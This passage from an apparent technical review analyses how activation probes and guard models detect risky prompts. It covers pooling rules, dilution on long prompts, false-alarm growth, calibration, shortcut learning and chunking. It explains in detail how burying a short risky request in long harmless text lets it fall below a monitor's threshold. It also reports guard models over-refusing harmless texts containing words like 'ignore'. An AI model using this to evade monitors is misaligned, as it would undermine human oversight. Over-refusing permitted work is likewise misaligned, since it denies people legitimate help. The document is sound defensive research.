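All the newer probes in the study first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a new vector yⱼ for token j. They then use several heads, each with its own learned vectors, and add up the results. The attention probe is

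S = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

where h runs over the heads and j over all tokens in the prompt. The second design, MultiMax, drops the query vectors and takes the highest value in each head:

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Different heads can select different tokens, so one head might respond to a named piece of software and another to a request for an exploit. Adding harmless text can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it cannot dilute the evidence.

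The third design, the rolling attention probe, applies attention inside a window of ten tokens, moves the window along the prompt and keeps the highest result. For one head and a window that ends at token t,

r(t) = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ), with j from t − 9 to t

and the output is the highest r(t). Kramár and colleagues write the weights as a softmax over the whole prompt, but its denominator appears both above and below the fraction line and cancels. Each window's result therefore depends only on ten tokens, however long the prompt is.

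In the running example, a single indicative token among nine uninformative ones gets 99.7% of the weight in its window (2,981/2,990), and the output is 3.99 at any prompt length. The 40-token average of McKenzie and colleagues would give a ten-token request only a quarter of the weight and an output of 1. Attention inside the window removes this second form of dilution, which occurs within the window itself. It can also suppress a harmless token with a high value, which MultiMax cannot do.

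The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. An early design was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design multiplies each token's values by learned positive factors, called gates, and keeps both the highest and the lowest result in each coordinate, so low extremes can also count as evidence.

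### Results on short and long prompts

The table gives the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report. The last two rows are for language models instructed to classify the prompt from its text.

| Classifier | Short: missed | Short: false alarms | Long: missed | Long: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
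| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.74% | 0.1% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 0.7% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

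The short and long risky prompts come from different requests, so a difference of a few points between the columns can't be attributed to length. Large differences are better evidence of a length effect. The attention probe was one of the better classifiers on short prompts, but it missed seven of every eight long risky prompts. A prompt of 900,000 tokens is at least 90 times as long as any short one. For the indicative tokens to keep the same share of the softmax weight, the gap between their scores and those of the other tokens would have to grow by at least ln 90, or about 4.5. Training on short prompts did not require the probe to produce such a gap.

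Probes that use a hard max or windows showed the opposite pattern. The moving average, MultiMax, rolling attention and AlphaEvolve's final design all caught at least 95% of the long risky prompts, but their false alarm rates on long harmless prompts ranged from 1.23% for rolling attention to 13.55% for the moving average. Long prompts contain more harmless tokens that happen to score high, and a threshold set on short prompts doesn't account for them.

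The moving average looks much worse here than in Anthropic's study, partly because the two studies measured detection differently. Cunningham and colleagues scored it over a range of false alarm rates on the test data, while Kramár and colleagues set a threshold on short prompts and kept it when they changed the prompt length. The two versions of the probe may also differ. In the Anthropic formula, each token's score is at most 1, so one token can raise the average by at most ½. The formula in the Gemini study averages the raw scores, which have no upper limit.

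Small changes to a maximum-based design could have large effects. MultiMax with 20 heads missed none of the long risky prompts but flagged 82.14% of the harmless ones. A probe trained with ordinary attention and switched to MultiMax afterwards flagged 43.97% of the harmless prompts. The rolling attention probe did much better after the same switch, missing 1.73% of the risky prompts and flagging 1.85% of the harmless ones, though its results varied more between training runs.

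### Checking the claims

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed most of the risky long prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their statement, when introducing MultiMax, that the probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it raises too many false alarms. They also describe MultiMax as a way to prevent dilution, which fits the results.

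We can't tell from these numbers whether the evidence had disappeared from the attention probe's output or had only fallen below the threshold. In the running example, a risky prompt of a million tokens still scores 0.12 and a harmless one with no stray tokens scores 0, so a lower threshold would separate them. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so its threshold could have been lower at that length. The study does not report how reliably the probe scored long risky prompts above long harmless ones, which would settle the question.

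The sample of risky long prompts also seems to have been small. Most miss rates in that column are multiples of 1/231. The mean probe's 99.13% is 229/231, attention's 87.88% is 203/231 and rolling attention's 3.03% is 7/231. This suggests about 231 test prompts, although one table in the study lists 1,718. According to another passage, only 436 of 2,147 prompts remained after the team removed those that matched training data. The false alarm rates fit the 812 harmless prompts that the study lists.

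On this reading, AlphaEvolve's design missed 11 of the 231 prompts, rolling attention missed 7 and MultiMax missed 1. The standard 95% interval for the miss rate is 2.7% to 8.3% for AlphaEvolve's design and 1.5% to 6.1% for rolling attention, so the test cannot show which of those two is better. The gap between rolling attention's 7 misses and the attention probe's 203 is far too large to be chance. Kramár and colleagues also found no reliable difference in overall error between rolling attention and AlphaEvolve's design, but their method measured variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from a small test set.

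AlphaEvolve's design and rolling attention reportedly handle long prompts even though their parameters were trained only on short ones. But AlphaEvolve selected its designs partly by their errors on long prompts. According to the main text, the search left out harmless long prompts, but an appendix lists a weight of 40 for those prompts and 4 for risky long ones. In either case, the search used some long prompts. The team tested the design on new prompts built in the same way, so the result does not show that a search using only short prompts would have found it.

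Kramár and colleagues argue that this had little effect, since the design also did well on another model and other datasets. Those datasets are weak evidence because they have no prompts of comparable length. People can also tune a design to a test. The team chose rolling attention as their main probe after comparing test results, and they raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because a weight of 1 led to very high miss rates.

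The results at the earlier setting show how much the threshold matters, but the threshold was not the only change. The weight also affected which training run the team kept.

| Probe | Missed, weight 5 | Missed, weight 1 | False alarms, weight 5 | False alarms, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 87.88% | 92.21% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Moving average | 1.73% | 4.76% | 13.55% | 4.19% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 3.90% | 7.76% | 3.33% |
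| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 9.96% | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.76% | 30.30% | 1.72% | 0.25% |

AlphaEvolve's design and rolling attention look almost equal at the first setting. At the second, AlphaEvolve's design misses three times as many prompts, though its false alarm rate is slightly lower. An operator who wants very few false alarms has a clear reason to prefer rolling attention.

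Kramár and colleagues also combine the error rates on all nine test sets into one weighted total. In their main results, the rolling attention probe with MultiMax pooling has a total of 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that this probe outperforms every language model they tested. At the earlier setting, ordinary rolling attention has a lower total than both models, with 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

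The published totals do not match the stated weights. The nine error rates give those totals, up to rounding, if each miss rate has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, the totals would be about 4.2% instead of 2.64% for rolling attention, 7.3% instead of 3.53% for ordinary attention, and 3.1% instead of 2.04% for Flash. Rolling attention still beats ordinary attention by a wide margin, and Flash still beats both. The weighting does not affect the separate rates for long prompts.

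### Training on long prompts

The most direct remedy is to include long prompts in training. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long risky prompts and raised false alarms on 1.17% of harmless ones. Neither figure is a multiple of 1/231 or 1/812, so the team may have tested this probe on a different set of prompts, and its small lead over rolling attention may not be meaningful. A different test set could not explain the much larger drop in the miss rate, from 87.88% to 1.34%. Softmax attention can work on prompts of nearly a million tokens if the probe is trained on prompts of that length.

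The study does not show what the probe learned. It could have learned to score indicative tokens far above the others, but for ten of them to get half the weight among 900,000, the gap would have to be 11.4. It could also have learned larger values for the indicative tokens, or kept a weak output and used a lower threshold. With any of the three, the probe would still be open to dilution at some greater length.

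Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because of memory. If each token's activation has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up 7.4 gigabytes, and those for a thousand such prompts take up 7.4 terabytes. These sizes are illustrative, since Google has not published Gemini's dimensions. The full set of activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team built software to move it in and out in batches.

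A factor of 22 is a serious obstacle for a search that trains thousands of designs, but it matters much less for a company that trains one final probe, because probes are small. Windows are therefore most useful during development, or for teams that lack the hardware to store activations for long prompts. A probe could also combine the two methods, but Kramár and colleagues do not report a rolling attention probe trained on long prompts.

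### Updating an attention probe token by token

Attention inside a language model becomes expensive on long text because every token has its own query and has to be compared with the tokens before it. A simple attention probe has one fixed query per head, so its cost grows only in proportion to length. Kramár and colleagues give an update that needs no stored activations. For each head, the probe keeps its current output Sₙ and the sum Zₙ of exp(aⱼ) over the tokens so far. When a token arrives with attention score aₙ₊₁ and value vₙ₊₁:

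1. Add the new term to the sum: Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + exp(aₙ₊₁).
2. Compute the new token's share of the weight: β = exp(aₙ₊₁)/Zₙ₊₁.
3. Move the output towards the new value: Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + β(vₙ₊₁ − Sₙ).

The result is exactly the same as computing softmax over all tokens at once. In practice the probe stores the logarithm of Z, because the sum can become too large for the computer to represent. A rolling attention probe needs only the last ten scores and values, plus the highest window result so far.

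The update also shows dilution token by token. Suppose the ten indicative tokens of the running example come after 10,000 uninformative ones. Just before the first indicative token, the sum Z is 10,000 and the output is 0. That token gets a share of 2,981/12,981, or 23%, and raises the output to 0.92. The fourth raises it past the threshold of 2, and after the tenth it is 3.0. Each later uninformative token moves the output slightly back towards zero, and after 19,810 of them it is back at 2.

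A monitor would detect this request if it checked the output at every token, but could miss it if it checked only at the end. Recording the highest output would not help if the request came at the end of a million uninformative tokens, because the output would never rise above 0.12. The update reduces the computation that attention needs on long prompts, but doesn't change how attention distributes weight.

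### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can serve as the first stage of a cascade, where it handles the clear cases and leaves the rest to a classifier that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The share of prompts deferred to the second stage is 8% in one of the study's figures but about 3% in an appendix. Most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

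The other two teams select cases differently. Cunningham and colleagues pass every prompt below one threshold and send all the others to the second stage. The cost for harmless traffic is then

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the second classifier

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe sends on. Their moving-average probe cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Sometimes the pair did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, because the two made different mistakes and the probe removed some of the other's false alarms.

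McKenzie and colleagues send the prompts whose scores are closest to the median to a second classifier, then average the two classifiers' scores. With one fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model as the second classifier, sending it 40% of the prompts matched the result of using it on all of them. Half the prompts in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median score was near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic, nearly every prompt is harmless, so the prompts closest to the median would be typical harmless ones, and an operator would need another rule for choosing uncertain cases.

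Deferral does not by itself correct dilution, because a diluted risky prompt can score about the same as a harmless one, fall below the lower threshold, and never reach the language model. In the first stage, a low miss rate on long prompts matters more than a low false alarm rate, because the second stage can reject false alarms.

The moving-average probe would suit this role. If an operator sent every long prompt the probe flagged to Gemini 2.5 Flash and acted only when Flash agreed, the rates in the Gemini study imply a false alarm rate of at most 0.7%, which is Flash's own rate. The miss rate would be between 6.06%, if Flash also missed everything the probe missed, and 7.79%, if their misses never overlapped. Flash would have to read 13.55% of the harmless long prompts, which is costly at 900,000 tokens each. Using Flash Lite to save money would raise the miss rate to at least 55.41%,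 because the smaller model misses most of the harmful long prompts itself.

### Later tests on longer text

Several later studies also compare pooling rules, mostly for tasks other than detecting risky prompts. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a comparison probe for tasks that include classifying the safety of prompts in several languages. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares several pooling rules for detecting harmful intent in text about chemistry. Both the pooling rule and the choice of activations affected its results. Probes that read the outputs of a layer's attention or feed-forward part scored 7% to 12% higher than probes that read the more common choice, the running total passed from layer to layer.

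*Max-pooling Network Revisited* directly compares two lengths, though its probes detect false statements in a model's answers instead of risk in prompts. Three models answered the same kinds of question with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Hard max had the highest average score for all three models at both limits. In every condition, mean pooling and hard max both beat probes that read a single fixed position. On the largest model's longer answers, hard max led two other pooling methods by no more than 0.005. Even at the higher limit, the answers averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens.

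*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a less favourable result for learned weights. An attention probe consistently did worse than a linear probe with mean pooling when both used responses represented in a form meant to carry over from one language model to another. In tests that moved probes between models on one dataset, the gap was smallest for short responses and remained substantial for long ones.

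Balancing the two classes in training and penalising large weights more strongly narrowed the gap on long responses but did not close it. The gap may remain because an attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as how to classify them, and has few examples to learn from when one class is rare. Attention pooling does not fail in general, since the attention probe came close to the mean with ordinary activations from a single model. An operator with few risky examples might still get better results by training a simple linear probe and applying a window afterwards, as the Anthropic team did, than by training a query vector on the same data.

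## Why do the strongest tokens raise false alarms, and what reduces them?

A probe that keeps only its highest token score avoids dilution, but it gives every harmless token a separate chance to cause a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token scores above the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. The probe passes a harmless prompt of n tokens only if all n stay below the threshold, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

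false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens, 1% of those with 10,000, 9.5% of those with 100,000 and 63% of those with a million, even though its accuracy on each token is the same.

To keep the rate at 0.1% for million-token prompts, the operator has to lower p to one in a billion. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, this means raising the threshold from 4.75 to 6 standard deviations above their mean. The higher threshold misses more indicative tokens. If an indicative token's score averages 6 standard deviations above the harmless mean, with the same spread as the harmless scores, it exceeds the lower threshold 89% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time.

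### When scores rise and fall together

The formula assumes that tokens are independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold for any correlation between tokens. The false-alarm rate for the whole prompt is at least p and at most np, capped at 100%. For a million-token prompt with p at one in a million, the rate could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

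In real text, neighbouring tokens often score high together. If false crossings come in runs of ten, a million tokens contain 0.1 runs on average, and the false alarm rate drops from 63% to 9.5%. This correlation may be one reason MultiMax, in tests by Kramár and colleagues, flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts rather than the 24% or more expected from its rate on short ones if token scores were independent.

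False crossings also cluster by subject. Suppose they all occur in the 1% of documents that deal with toxicology. A million-token toxicology document then contains about a hundred of them, so the probe flags practically every such document. The overall false alarm rate for documents of this length is 1%, but nearly all of the false alarms affect toxicologists.

### Setting the threshold for a given length

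An average over all traffic can also hide a high false alarm rate on long prompts. Suppose 99.9% of harmless prompts have 1,000 tokens and the rest have a million. If tokens are independent and p is one in a million, the system flags only 0.16% of all harmless prompts but 63% of the long ones. A threshold that rises with prompt length would correct this, but calculating it from a formula requires knowing how the scores are distributed and how strongly they are correlated.

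It is safer to measure the highest score in each of many harmless prompts of the relevant length and set the threshold from those maxima. The measurements then already include any correlation within a prompt. Gao works out how many prompts this takes. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless prompts, then being confident (at level 1 − δ) that the true false alarm rate is at most α requires

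m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is above α, the chance that none of the m prompts exceeds it is less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the operator needs 59 prompts. For a rate of 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995, and if each prompt has a million tokens, the model has to process about three billion tokens to set the threshold.

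The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, and a probe that meets it may still miss every risky prompt. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction it has just read, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC measures average ranking, so it can be high even when no risky examples score above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

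### Averaging out chance spikes

The probe described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads an exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the model's response so far. In training, it averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

One token with a freak score moves this sliding-window mean by only a sixteenth of the excess. If the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 16 has a standard deviation of ¼. When m of the 16 tokens are indicative and each scores θ above the background, their signal is mθ/16, and the ratio of signal to noise is

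(mθ/16) / (1/4) = mθ/4

A single indicative token read by itself has a ratio of θ, so averaging helps if more than four of the 16 tokens are indicative and hurts if fewer than four are. Averaging makes a ten-token request stand out 2.5 times as clearly as any one of its tokens read alone, but it makes an isolated incriminating word stand out only a quarter as clearly.

The same calculation gives 10θ/√M for a ten-token request in a window of M tokens, if M is at least ten. At M = 100 this falls to θ, which is no better than a single token. The Anthropic team also got its best results with windows of about 16 tokens, and worse results with much shorter or longer ones. In practice, correlation between neighbouring tokens reduces the benefit.

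### Penalising confident mistakes

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but this probe must produce a score at every token so that it can stop a response in progress. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but only one later becomes harmful. If every position counts equally in training, the opening receives conflicting labels, which push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout it.

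The Anthropic team instead weights each position by the softmax of its own window score:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

Here ℓₜ is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label at position t. The temperature τ is 1. For example, an invented exchange might have 1,000 window positions, 990 scoring −4 and ten scoring 4.

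| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give the harmless part a low score and the rest a high one, but equal weights penalise it heavily for the low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high scores are a false alarm, but equal weights barely penalise the probe for them. Softmax weights penalise the probe lightly in the first case and heavily in the second.

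These weights spread out as exchanges get longer, as attention weights do. The ten high positions get 97% of the weight when there are 1,000 positions, 60% when there are 20,000, and 3% when there are a million. Training on very long exchanges could therefore bring back much of the problem with equal weights. The team's comparison used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens.

The window mean and the softmax-weighted loss each reduced misses at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary chats, and using both reduced them most. A loss based on the highest score so far, which has the same gradient problem as hard max, did worse.

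Despite both changes, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate language-model classifiers it was compared with, although all of them had the same false alarm rate on ordinary chats. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the system's decisions did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The combined system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second classifier cleared about 99% of those it received.

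### Legitimate work on dangerous subjects

The false alarms on scientific requests are systematic. Averaging does little to reduce them, because a report on nerve agents can score high in every window. Adding more harmless text about cooking to the training set would not help much either.

Probes with max pooling can raise false alarms even on short requests, as Schwarz (2026) showed in *The Entanglement Wall*. Schwarz trained one such probe on each of five language models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic and in a similar form. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. No request had more than 64 tokens,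 so length cannot explain these false alarms.

The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Even with thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 23% to 33%. More flexible classifiers trained on the original data raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

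Probes trained on the matched pairs themselves learned the distinction in all three models that Schwarz tested this way. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the probes had not learned to use it from the original training set, where topic alone nearly separated the classes. A probe trained on a wide range of legitimate technical requests should do better.

XSTest, a common test of this weakness, contains 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as "kill" for stopping a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard model that reasons about a prompt before deciding flagged 4.8% of them. Schwarz's probes also flagged few XSTest prompts, but they flagged most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. A low rate on XSTest therefore shows that a classifier can tell a computer process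 from a person, but not that it can distinguish malware analysis from malware deployment.

Guard models can also raise more false alarms when a prompt contains more alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. Granite, a guard model, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, or 2 and 12 of about 113 prompts. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. ShieldGemma flagged none, but it also missed most unsafe passages in the long-text tests by Chen and colleagues, so it may have avoided false alarms partly because it rarely flags anything.

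Training can change which harmless texts raise false alarms without stopping a model from relying on certain words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist injected instructions on 61 harmless samples. Models trained with one method refused about 70% of texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Models trained with another method had learned to react to the combination of word and subject, refusing 3% to 7% of ordinary texts but 45% to 65% of texts about security.

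### Shortcuts from the training data

Classifiers can also learn to recognise where a text comes from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, several of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Any sign that a text comes from one of those datasets, such as the layout of an email, can therefore predict its label.

Fomin looked for these shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features out of about 131,000. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The classifier learned a weight for every feature, and Fomin retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset-dependent shortcut if, in at least one of these runs, its weight changed sign or fell to half or less of its original value. Of the 50 features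 with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts.

That percentage depends on the model and the cut-off for counting a feature as a shortcut. It was 44% for a larger Gemma model. For the original Llama model, it ranged from 14% with a stricter cut-off to 56% with a looser one. Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the classifier's poorer results on unfamiliar datasets.

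An unfamiliar source had a much clearer effect on false alarms. A related probe, which read the activations directly, wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron business emails when its training data included other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when Fomin left the whole collection out. The two figures come from different samples of emails, but the gap is large. Both classifiers read only the last token of the user's message, so hard max cannot be the cause, and replacing it with another pooling rule would not remove this kind of error.

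*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a shortcut involving Wikipedia text that a small classifier, Prompt Guard 2, learned during training. As training continued, the classifier got better at detecting attacks embedded in Wikipedia text, but its false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% for every other source of text. Overall F1 was slightly higher with the shortcut, so a developer who chose the version with the highest F1 would have picked the one that raised more false alarms on harmless Wikipedia text. This classifier would also have flagged much of the encyclopedia text that other researchers use as uninformative filler.

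### Averaging the eight highest windows

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, by He, Sel and colleagues, tries to make probes less dependent on keywords. The probe uses the same 16-token window means as Anthropic's, but a different training loss. It averages the eight highest window means to get one score for the exchange:

S = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest z̄ₜ)

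The idea is that one alarming word should not be enough, because several windows have to support the verdict. For harmless exchanges, the training also penalises variation in the window scores. It gives each window a weight pₜ between 0 and 1 that increases with its score, and computes the weighted variance

V = Σₜ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ

where μ is the weighted mean of the scores. It then adds 0.01 × V to the loss. The penalty does not apply to harmful exchanges, because their evidence may really be in a few separate places.

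However, the eight windows can all contain the same evidence. A new window starts at every token, so each token (except near the ends of the text) lies in 16 windows. A run of L tokens fits completely inside 17 − L windows, so any run of up to nine tokens fits inside at least eight. The table compares the rule with a version that allows no overlap between windows. Ordinary tokens score 0.

| Tokens with high scores | Highest window | Top 8, overlapping | Top 8, no overlap |
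|---|---|---|---|
| One token scoring 40 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.31 |
| One run of ten tokens scoring 4 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 0.31 |
| Eight separate runs of ten tokens scoring 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With overlapping windows, a single outlier token gets the same score as eight separate dangerous passages. Windows without overlap would correct this but would also reduce the score of a single short request to an eighth. A classifier that requires evidence from several places will therefore miss a sixty-word request in an encyclopedia document, unless the request fills several windows by itself.

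The variance penalty's formula also doesn't match its aim. He and colleagues intend the penalty to favour evidence that forms a continuous span, but the formula contains no positions, so V is the same whether the high-scoring windows are together or scattered. If 984 windows score −4 and 16 score 4, V is about 6.1 and the penalty is 0.06, compared with a main loss of 4.0 for the same false alarm. If every window scores 4, as might happen in a long technical conversation, V is zero and only the main loss penalises the false alarm. He and colleagues acknowledge that the probe does worse on professional conversations dense with technical terms.

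### How much the new loss helps

The new loss improved results on biological risks by a wide margin. The table shows the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, with the false alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. A perfect classifier would score 100.

| Training loss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted windows | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
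| Softmax-weighted windows, with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top 8 windows, with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the gain comes from the top-8 rule, and the penalty adds 2 to 3 points. At a 1% false alarm rate, He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in detection over strong earlier probes. This may mean percentage points, because the 16.80% improvement they report in the logarithmic measure is the difference in points between 82.15 and 65.35. If an earlier probe caught half the harmful exchanges, a relative gain of 35.55% would raise detection to 68%, while a gain of 35.55 points would raise it to 86%.

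These scores are averages over two test sets. The harmless examples are ordinary chats in the first set and conversations about biology in the second. For the Qwen model, the published averages imply that the new loss improved on softmax weighting by about 7 points on the first set and 32 on the second. The new loss thus helped more when harmless and harmful text had the same subject, which is where systematic false alarms are most likely.

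Because the windows can overlap, the gain may not come from requiring separate pieces of evidence. The top-8 loss gives no weight to the thousands of other windows, so it avoids the dispersion that affects softmax weights. It also spreads each update over several neighbouring windows, which makes training less erratic than with hard max. He and colleagues compared the top 4, 8 and 16 windows and got the best results with 8, but a single token can account for all 16. Separating these explanations would require comparisons with the single highest window and with non-overlapping windows.

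The rule also applies only in training. In use, the probe smooths its scores with a moving average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.1. Increasing this weight, which makes earlier scores count for less, made results steadily worse.

The new loss had a smaller advantage in a direct test of keyword dependence. He and colleagues generated 448 clearly innocent prompts containing biological-weapons vocabulary, in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the main test sets. The top-8 probe beat the softmax-weighted one by 1.5 and 2.7 points of AUROC on two models, but ranked second on both. Most probes also flagged questions about strategy in a computer game where the player spreads a disease.

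In the paper's ablation table, the full method beat softmax weighting on chemistry by 2.8 points on both Llama and Qwen and by 1.7 on Gemma, but the paper's text gives these gains as 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points. On Llama, results varied between training runs by nearly as much as the gain in the table. Harmless chats about chemistry remained much harder than those about other subjects. On Llama, the full method scored 68.0 on the chemistry chats and 87.6 on the others.

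The method lost its advantage on the general high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues. He and colleagues write that it trailed the strongest baseline by at most 1.4 points, but averaging the results for the six datasets in their table gives larger gaps. The attention probe beat it by 3.2 points on Llama, 2.4 on Qwen and 4.4 on Gemma, and even mean pooling beat it on all three models. He and colleagues suggest that these texts, at about 300 tokens, are too short to show sustained intent, and that the labels rest on loose definitions. The method may also have done worse because the right label often depends on the whole text.

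The biological and chemical exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens is 300 times as long. If a probe has a 1% false alarm rate at 3,000 tokens and separate stretches of that length are independent, it would flag

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of harmless prompts at 900,000 tokens. Correlation would probably make the real figure lower, but an operator would still need a higher threshold for such prompts. He and colleagues did not test how many harmful ones the probe would then miss.

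## Can a trained guard model be repaired without retraining?

An engineer can replace a probe's pooling rule, but a guard model pools inside its attention heads, so changing how it weighs tokens usually means retraining it. Chen and colleagues took the six guards whose attention they had studied and tested two repairs that leave the parameters unchanged. Chunked detection gives the guard less text at a time. Head sharpening keeps the text whole and concentrates the attention of a few heads.

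### Judging the text in chunks

Chunked detection has three steps:

1. Cut the text into consecutive chunks of W words that do not overlap. W is 64, 128, 256 or 512.
2. Run the guard on each chunk separately.
3. Flag the whole text if the guard labels any chunk unsafe.

A sixty-word request makes up 12% of a 512-word chunk and 47% of a 128-word chunk, and text in other chunks can't draw attention away from it. The last step takes a hard max over chunks instead of tokens.

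The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* already recommends splitting prompts longer than the model's 512-token context window into segments and scanning them in parallel. The recommendation is meant to address the window's size, but splitting also counters dilution.

The table shows the averages for the six guards on texts of 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues don't list recall for the four chunk sizes, so those figures are estimates from the other two columns.

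| Text per verdict | Chunks | F1 | False alarm rate | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 40.2 | about 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5% | about 95% |

Every chunk size nearly doubles F1, and the four scores are within about two points of each other. But the false alarm rate is more than twice as high with the smallest chunks as with the largest. F1 barely reflects this difference because 58% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, so even a classifier that flagged every text would have an F1 of 73.3. At this length, 256-word chunks have the highest F1, but an operator would probably prefer 512-word chunks, which have an F1 0.6 points lower and a false alarm rate 10 points lower.

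Chunking doesn't help with short texts. At 256 words, the original guards had a slightly higher F1 (82.7) than any chunked version (81.9 at most).

### How false alarms add up

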